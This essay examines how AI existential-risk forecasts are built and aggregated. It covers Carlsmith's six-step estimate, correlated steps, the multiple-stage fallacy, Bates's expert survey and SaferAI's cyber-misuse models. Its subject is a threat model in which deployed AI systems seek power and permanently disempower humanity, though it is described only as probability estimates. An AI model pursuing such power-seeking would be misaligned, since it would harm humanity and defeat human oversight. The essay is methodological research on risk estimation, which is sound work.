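Just as investment can move every growth rate in a timeline model, a forecaster's worldview can move every step of a risk estimate.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it, such as research, hacking or persuasion. His argument has six steps, all by 2070:

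| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
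| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith assigns conditional probabilities to the six steps, so multiplying them is correct. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six. In May 2022 he noted that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

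He gives three warnings about this method. People may find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps happened, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the final estimate. The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps does not.

As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, slightly below his first answer. This is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent with it. The shorter version also drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every case in the longer version and some others. Its product should therefore be at least as high as the first answer.

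Carlsmith gets a risk of 1% or less when he chooses low values for every step, and about 40% when he chooses high values. Moving every step in the same direction treats his errors as fully correlated. He also sampled the steps from ranges, which gave a narrower spread, but he notes that this misses some correlations. If the two ends of the range were rival worldviews, a weighted average of 5% would put roughly a tenth of the weight on the more pessimistic one, and an average of 10% would put about a quarter on it.

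### Two worldviews and six steps

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared worldview can matter. A forecaster thinks two worldviews are equally likely. In the first, AI is hard to control and institutions respond badly, so each of six steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.9. In the second, each step has a probability of 0.3. The steps are independent within each worldview.

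The average probability of each step is 0.6. Multiplying the averages gives

0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%

But the catastrophe has a probability of 0.9⁶ = 53% in the first worldview and 0.3⁶ = 0.07% in the second, so the correct answer is

(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2 ≈ 26.6%

This is almost six times as high, although the correlation between any two steps is only 0.375.

The forecaster can get the same answer by multiplying, if she updates her beliefs after each step. Every step is three times as likely in the first worldview as in the second, so each one that happens triples the odds on the first worldview:

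| Step | Belief in the first worldview before the step | Probability of the step | Probability that all steps so far happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 | 30% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 0.90 | 27% |

The multiplication is therefore sound. The first calculation was wrong because it used 0.6 at every step, ignoring what the forecaster would learn from the steps that had already happened. She needs to update after each one. If she raised her probability to 0.75 after the first step and left it there, she would get 14%, about half the correct answer.

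Failing to condition on worldview can cause an even larger proportional error for a sceptic. A sceptic who gives the first worldview a weight of only 1% has an average probability of 0.306 for each step. Multiplying six of these gives 0.08%, while the correct answer is 0.6%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the worldview she considers very unlikely.

The size of the correction depends on how different the worldviews are. If their probabilities for each step were 0.7 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the average would still be 0.6, but the correct answer would be only 6.7%.

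Carlsmith's numbers alone don't clearly show whether he conditioned each step enough on the earlier ones. His probabilities don't rise steadily as they do in the table, but that could be because his steps differ in difficulty. His explanations show that he updated at least sometimes. For example, he writes that the second and third steps make the fourth much more likely.

### The same error in nuclear safety

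Nuclear engineers identified this problem decades earlier. Suppose a reactor has two pumps of the same type, and an accident requires both to fail. Nobody knows the exact failure probability q for this type of pump. If it is higher than the engineers think, it is higher for both pumps. Even if the pumps fail independently once q is known, the probability that both fail is

E[q²] = E[q]² + var(q)

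A simulation that draws a separate value of q for each pump leaves out the variance. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this mistake in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), and engineers now call the link between the two estimates state-of-knowledge correlation. The same formula applies to the worldview example, where each step's probability has mean 0.6 and variance 0.09 across the two worldviews. The probability of both of the first two steps is therefore 0.6² + 0.09 = 0.45, as in the table.

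The effect grows with uncertainty and with the number of pumps. Suppose, for example, that q is lognormal with a mean of 0.001 and a 95th percentile five times its median. The correlation then makes two pumps 2.6 times as likely to both fail as separate draws imply, and three pumps about 18 times as likely to all fail.

Nuclear risk analysts now have formal guidance on this problem. Under the standard from ASME and ANS, two US engineering societies, they should account for state-of-knowledge correlation when it is significant. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, explains how to treat it when meeting that standard. EPRI wrote the guide to complement advice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) revised in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. The NRC also endorses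 the industry's consensus standards, with some exceptions, in Regulatory Guide 1.200.

The usual solution is to draw q once in each run and use it for every pump of that type. An AI risk model could likewise draw one worldview per run and take the probabilities of all the steps from it. The AI modeller has a harder job, however, because engineers can estimate q from failure records, while no such records show how the difficulty of controlling AI is related to the quality of governments' responses.

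### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints. The first is that forecasters fail to condition on the earlier stages, or know they should but update too little. The second is that they overlook other routes to the same outcome. The third is that people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

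Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities and saw no other significant route to revival. He accepts that it is hard to imagine having watched several surprising things happen, and considers this a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he still defends the method, which businesses use to predict how many website visitors will become customers. He thinks it works much better for them than guessing the overall rate.

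Those businesses can count how many people who reached one stage went on to the next, so they can estimate the conditional probabilities from data. AI forecasters have to imagine each stage, so they can't use such counts to correct a failure to update on the earlier ones.

Soares makes the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate is 5%, which lies between them. Soares also argues that if the first few surprising steps did happen, some underlying force would probably be driving the whole series, so the later conditional probabilities should be very high.

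The two-worldview example supports this only up to a point. The probability of each step approaches 0.9 because that is its value in the first worldview. If the later steps each had a probability of only 0.7 even in the most pessimistic plausible worldview, updating between worldviews could not raise them above 0.7.

Soares assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six steps: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Their product is 69%, while his probabilities for the three-step version gave 77%. He takes the difference as a sign that he too had failed to condition enough, although some of it could arise because the shorter argument covers more cases. The gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5% is far larger. Since both men multiplied the same steps, most of their disagreement is about the probabilities they assigned. Soares could answer that the format influenced Carlsmith's probabilities,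 but that wouldn't establish how much.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism and said he had been considering a stronger link between the fourth and fifth steps, since a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be close to one in which humanity loses control. Raising the probability of the fifth step from 40% to 70% would increase his overall estimate from 5% to 9%.

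Carlsmith was less sure what would link the other steps. A very fast takeoff or generally incompetent institutions might affect several of them, but he saw little reason for the difficulty of controlling AI to be related to when AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he could think of between these was whether Yudkowsky was right about AI in general. This would be dependence in knowledge, because if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one question, Carlsmith would trust him more on the others, even if the underlying facts were unrelated.

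### When a long chain really is unlikely

Some events do require many unlikely things to happen, such as Carlsmith's example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Treating this as one event would hide how improbable it is. He thinks a forecaster should divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie and make any common cause a separate step. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter added that good forecasters often break questions into steps. For example, people tend to overestimate how often a crisis leads to war, and thinking through the intermediate steps lowers their estimates.

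Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer provide a test case in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and give ten conditions for it to arrive by 2043:

| Condition | Probability, given the earlier conditions |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
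| Running it costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Since these probabilities are conditional too, a critic has to argue that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer didn't update enough.

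Suppose they hadn't updated at all on the first five conditions, which concern technology and industry. Suppose also that there are two equally likely worldviews, and that all five probabilities should be multiplied by 1.5 under one and by 0.5 under the other, as in the earlier example where 0.6 became 0.9 or 0.3. The forecast would then rise almost fourfold, to 1.5%. That is above the 1% limit claimed in the title, but transformative AGI by 2043 would still be very unlikely. For the forecast to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of 79%, compared with 58% now.

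Correlation can also lower some of the later probabilities. Fast technical progress might encourage governments to regulate AI or fight over the supply of chips. The sixth and eighth conditions could therefore be less likely under a worldview in which the first five are likely.

Yudkowsky's other objections may matter more here. The 16% estimate for cheap operation strongly affects the forecast, and raising it to 80% would bring the forecast to 2%. A critic can also question whether every condition is necessary. AGI as defined here includes physical work, so it plausibly requires robots, but AI could transform research or office work without them.

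A model that explicitly represents common causes can also produce a low estimate. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* replaces the single chain with a Bayesian network that includes them, and estimates a 1.7% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070. This is lower than Carlsmith's estimate, but the two models also use different assumptions, so the comparison doesn't show that adding common causes lowers the estimate.

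### Layers of safety that fail together

Safeguards can also fail for related reasons. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four ways for humanity to survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, society bans it, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

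Grossi objects to using 50% for the last layer, oversight. People may need well-behaved AI to oversee other AI, which is impossible if efforts to give AI safe goals have already failed. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on such AI, the chance falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on banning powerful AI, brings the risk to 10.4%.

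Grossi's correction is more convincing in its direction than in its size, which depends on dividing oversight into two or three kinds and treating them as equally likely. If only a tenth of oversight's chance of success depended on well-behaved AI, the risk would be 6.9%.

The safeguards could also share a cause of failure, such as institutions that handle new technology badly. The earlier malware example used invented numbers: weak and strong institutions are equally likely, and each layer has an 80% chance of failing if institutions are weak and a 20% chance if they are strong. With those numbers, the risk of catastrophe is 20.6%, more than three times the original figure.

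A failed safeguard can also weaken the next one. Grossi imagines an attempted ban that cuts research funding but doesn't stop powerful AI from emerging, leaving people with outdated methods for overseeing it.

Adding safeguards raises the same problem as adding steps to Carlsmith's argument. Grossi shows that adding four unknown ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, would cut the risk estimate from 6.25% to 0.39%. A modeller could make the risk look as small as she liked by listing more safeguards without considering whether they would fail together.

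Correlation has the opposite effect, lowering the estimate, when any one of several events would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are six routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 74%. If each route instead has a 35% chance in one worldview and 5% in another, the worldviews are equally likely, and the routes are independent within each worldview, the total falls to 59%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that a list of alternative routes can exaggerate a probability, just as a list of required steps can understate it.

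Which effect applies can depend on how someone frames the question. Soares suggests that survival might require three things: at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their illustrative probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that the goal should be to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that framing the problem as avoiding catastrophe may make estimates of the risk too low.

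If Soares set his three probabilities without accounting for a worldview that affects all of them, correcting them would raise the estimated chance of survival. With two equally likely worldviews, one making each requirement 30% more likely and the other 30% less likely, the estimate rises from 22.5% to 29%. Carlsmith doubts that all three requirements are strictly necessary, since a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. Comparing the requirements for catastrophe with those for survival is useful because the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 100%. If they don't, the forecaster has to decide which requirements are doubtful or which probabilities are wrong.

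### Do people's answers move together?

Surveys offer some evidence that a person's worldview affects their answers to many questions. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

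Someone could expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, so the results don't show which worldview is better.

The survey gives only limited evidence about correlation in general. Epoch AI reports no correlation coefficient, and the participants came mostly from the social media audience and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. The correlation might be stronger or weaker among a wider range of people. The survey also had no questions about the steps of an argument like Carlsmith's.

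*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament in which participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological weapons. Their answers may reflect a general view of how well humanity handles danger. They may also reflect how willing each person is to give very small probabilities.

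The correlation between steps across people's answers can differ from the dependence that one person should put in a model. Suppose half of a group holds a worldview that gives every step a probability of 0.9, and the other half holds one that gives every step 0.3. Their answers are perfectly correlated across people, yet each person may be certain of his own worldview and treat the steps as independent. Now suppose everyone considers the two worldviews equally likely. They all give 0.6 for the first step and 0.75 for the second if the first happens. Because their answers don't vary, a survey would show no correlation, even though each person believes the steps are strongly linked.

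A forecaster who doesn't know which group is right can still learn from their disagreement which worldviews to consider. But the share of people who hold a view may not match the probability that it is true, because they may have copied it from each other, or the survey may have attracted people who already held it.

Researchers have to ask a person for conditional forecasts to learn how that person links several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one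 percentage point.

Such a small expected change suggests that the disagreement doesn't depend mainly on any single near-term event, but several events in a row could still have a large effect. In the two-worldview example, a sceptic who starts with a weight of 1% on the first worldview should raise it to 21% after three steps towards catastrophe, and asking about one event at a time would miss most of that change.

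## A worked dispute: does mixing experts' answers hide AI risk?

A survey can record how each person links several questions, but an analyst can lose that information by combining answers from different people. This happened in an analysis of Carlsmith's six steps, and a short exchange with readers showed how much difference it made.

### Forecasts assembled from many people

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund estimated the risk at 15% if advanced AI is invented, and said that a figure below 3% would greatly change its priorities.

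Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates modeled the questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and excluded cases in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe.

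| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
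| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds. Bates converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took their geometric mean and converted the result back to a probability.

To get from 18.7% to 1.6%, Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. The usual estimate of the number of civilisations multiplies several very uncertain factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly picked one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them together.

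Bates did the same with the survey, taking the first step from one randomly chosen respondent, the second from another, and so on. The geometric mean of 5,000 such synthetic forecasts was 1.6%, and slightly over half were below 3%. Bates attributed the low figures to the way a single very low answer drags the product towards zero, while even an answer of 100% can't raise it.

### What shuffling removes

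Taking each step from a different respondent makes the steps independent, even if each person's own answers were closely related. One commenter on the essay illustrated the problem with two imaginary respondents. Aida gives every step a probability of 10%, so her overall risk is one in a million. Bjorn gives every step 99%, so his is 94%. A typical synthetic forecast takes three answers from each and arrives at 0.1%, which is far from both of their estimates.

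How much this matters depends on the type of average:

| Average of the forecasts | Each person's own answers | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The last row doesn't change because a geometric mean averages logarithms, which add up across the steps, and correlation doesn't affect the mean of a sum. Odds nearly equal probabilities when both are small, so the geometric mean of odds changes only because of large totals such as Bjorn's. The simple mean changes most because it includes the covariances between the steps, which shuffling sets to zero.

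Another commenter proposed a test. If people's answers to the six questions were unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own answers would give the same distribution as the synthetic forecasts. Bates made the calculation:

| Average of the forecasts | Shuffled answers | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raised the geometric mean by about 40% and the simple mean by 80%. Some respondents had skipped questions, which may account for a little of the difference. Bates also multiplied the simple means of the six steps and got 9.7%, almost exactly the simple mean of the synthetic forecasts, as expected when the steps are independent. The increase from 9.7% to 17.3% is therefore mostly due to dependence.

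Bates replied that shuffling might be lowering the result by about half, but that an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude.

### Which average is the risk?

The choice of average made a larger difference than shuffling, which removes the dependence between a respondent's answers. With each respondent's answers kept together, the simple mean is more than seven times the geometric mean. With or without shuffling, the geometric mean is below the 3% threshold in the Future Fund's contest and the simple mean is above it.

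Sandberg, Drexler and Ord asked how likely it is that we are alone, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising. If a coin toss instead decided whether the risk from AI was 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe would be the mean of the two, 18%.

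Bates thought either average was defensible and cared more about the distribution. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point to two large comparisons in which it combined forecasts more accurately than the simple mean. One supporter makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. If Aida and Bjorn disagree because they hold rival worldviews, each with a 50% chance of being right, the risk is 47%.

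The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a few extremely low answers. After another reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Keeping each person's answers together had a much smaller effect.

Bates considered the respondents consistent because multiplying their average answers for each step gave 18.7%, close to the 23.2% they gave when asked directly. But multiplying each person's own answers first, then taking the geometric mean across people, gives 2.3%, a tenth of the geometric mean of their direct answers. A few extreme respondents could explain much of this gap. The gap could also be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

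### Are the correlations too small to matter?

The essay had already listed correlated steps as a weakness of the method. Bates replied to the criticism by publishing a matrix of the correlations between respondents' answers. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, and more of the correlation was positive than negative, but most of it involved the question about how hard safe AI is to build. Bates concluded that the result would still hold.

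The matrix is less reassuring than it looks, because weak correlations can add up across the 15 pairs that six steps form. Bates highlighted correlations that were statistically significant at the 5% level, which with 42 respondents requires a correlation of about 0.30. As a rough illustration, suppose the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, and all the correlation between answers to different questions comes from two worldviews. An average correlation of about 0.3 would then be enough to raise the simple mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Many of the individual correlations behind that increase could fall just short of significance.

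Very low answers also came disproportionately from the same people. Five respondents gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. If those 19 answers had been scattered independently, we would expect about 0.3 people to have given three or more, but three people did. A correlation matrix can easily fail to show this clustering at the extremes.

Bates also pointed to a version of the model that merged closely related steps, leaving four instead of six. Its geometric mean was similar. But this version still took the estimates for its four steps from different people, so it could not show the effect of correlation between the steps.

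Bates has a stronger case on the shape of the distribution. When each person's answers stay together, the simple mean is still far above the geometric mean, so the forecasts are heavily skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. It is less clear that over half would still be below 3%. In the example of Aida and Bjorn, 89% of the shuffled forecasts are below 3%, but only one of the two people puts the risk that low. The recalculation gave the two averages but not the share below 3%, which Bates considered most important.

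### Real structure or shared error?

The commenter who proposed the test also asked whether an analyst should preserve the correlation. It may reflect how the world works, for example if incompetent institutions would make several steps more likely, or it may reflect the experts' own tendencies, such as general pessimism or a preference for extreme numbers.

Suppose half the respondents give every step 0.8 and the other half give every step 0.4 (invented figures). If one group is right about AI and we don't know which, the risk is

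(0.8⁶ + 0.4⁶) / 2 = 13.3%

Now suppose the true probability of each step is 0.6, the steps are independent, and the respondents differ only because some habitually give high estimates and others low ones. The risk is then 0.6⁶ = 4.7%, which equals the simple mean of the shuffled forecasts. Shuffling is the right correction here because the correlation comes entirely from the respondents. The geometric mean of the probabilities would still be too low, at 3.3%.

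For Bates's survey, the corresponding figures are 17.3% and 9.6%. If the correlation is partly real and partly habit, the best summary of the respondents' views is between the two figures. Neither figure corrects for a bias that all the respondents share. Such a bias is a serious possibility because the respondents are readers of three websites with overlapping audiences.

The survey provides weak evidence about which explanation is better. The self-described experts gave higher answers than the whole group on five of the six steps, but the step in which AI disempowers humanity accounts for about three-fifths of the difference between the two products on a log scale. General pessimism would have spread the difference more evenly. The experts and the wider group therefore seem to disagree mainly about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, though we can infer little from this about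 disagreements between individuals.

A better test would add questions unrelated to AI whose answers will soon be known. If people who give high probabilities to Carlsmith's steps also overestimate the probabilities of unrelated events, an analyst should correct each person's answers for that habit before multiplying them. This would be more precise than shuffling, which removes the real dependence along with the error.

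### The Analytica version of Carlsmith's model

The MTAIR project, whose diagram of AI risk appeared in an earlier section, later built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for probabilistic modelling. This version includes answers from the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on his report, and it uses those answers in two ways.

If a user selects several reviewers, the model multiplies each reviewer's own answers together and shows the results side by side. If the user instead asks for a distribution that represents the spread of opinion, the model fits a separate curve to the answers for each step and draws from each curve independently. Like Bates's synthetic forecasts, this discards the correlation between steps. The developers write that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model cannot represent them.

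They also used the model to examine Bates's result. Starting from Carlsmith's own answers, which give a risk of 5%, they added increasing uncertainty to each step. The median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. They concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion. If the model instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same added uncertainty would raise the median risk.

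The mean is stable only because the steps are independent. If they are positively correlated, greater uncertainty about them raises the mean, as in the earlier example with two worldviews. Independent draws therefore avoid the illusion of lower risk only if the user reads the mean, and even then they can understate the risk.

### Drawing one expert at a time

More recent models of AI misuse keep each expert's answers together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the research organisation SaferAI. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The models multiply the number of attackers by the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful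 attack.

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. So if an expert expects AI to attract many more attackers and also to make attacks succeed more often, both beliefs go into the same run. This is equivalent to multiplying each respondent's own answers in Bates's survey, with a range around each answer.

Picking one expert per run preserves only part of the dependence between inputs. The covariance between two inputs is the covariance between the experts' means plus the average covariance within each expert's own beliefs. The method keeps the first part, but the computer draws the chosen expert's inputs separately for a given level of AI capability, which sets the second part to zero unless the model includes a common cause. As an invented example, suppose disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute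 equally to the variance of two inputs. Even if the experts' means are perfectly correlated, the method gives an overall correlation of only 0.5. Including a correlation of 0.6 within each expert's beliefs would raise it to 0.8.

One such link is between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, since more people would presumably try an attack that was more likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this covariance. Including it would raise the expected damage, because the model multiplies the two inputs. When parameters share a known cause, such as the attacker's skill, they recommend making it a common parent in a Bayesian network. When the cause is unknown, they recommend a copula, though they left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity.

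The cyber report asks experts for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, given only the previous step and the AI's capability. It argues that this is sufficient because an attack needs every step. This is true if completing one step implies that all the earlier ones were completed. Otherwise, the earlier steps can give extra information about a shared cause. In the earlier example with two worldviews, conditioning each step only on the one before would roughly halve the answer. Conditioning on AI capability reduces this error, but other shared causes, such as a poorly defended target, could still produce it.

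Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, all produced by giving the same language model different professional profiles. These may share errors that five people would not, and picking one expert at a time can't reveal an error they all make. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts were also less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI.

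The published results compare human with simulated experts and show which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty, but they don't isolate the effect of keeping each expert's answers together. That effect would be easy to measure by rerunning each model with every input drawn from a different expert and comparing the expected damage and the chance of very large losses with the original results. In the ransomware model, the comparison would also show whether cybersecurity experts' answers are as closely linked as those of Bates's respondents.
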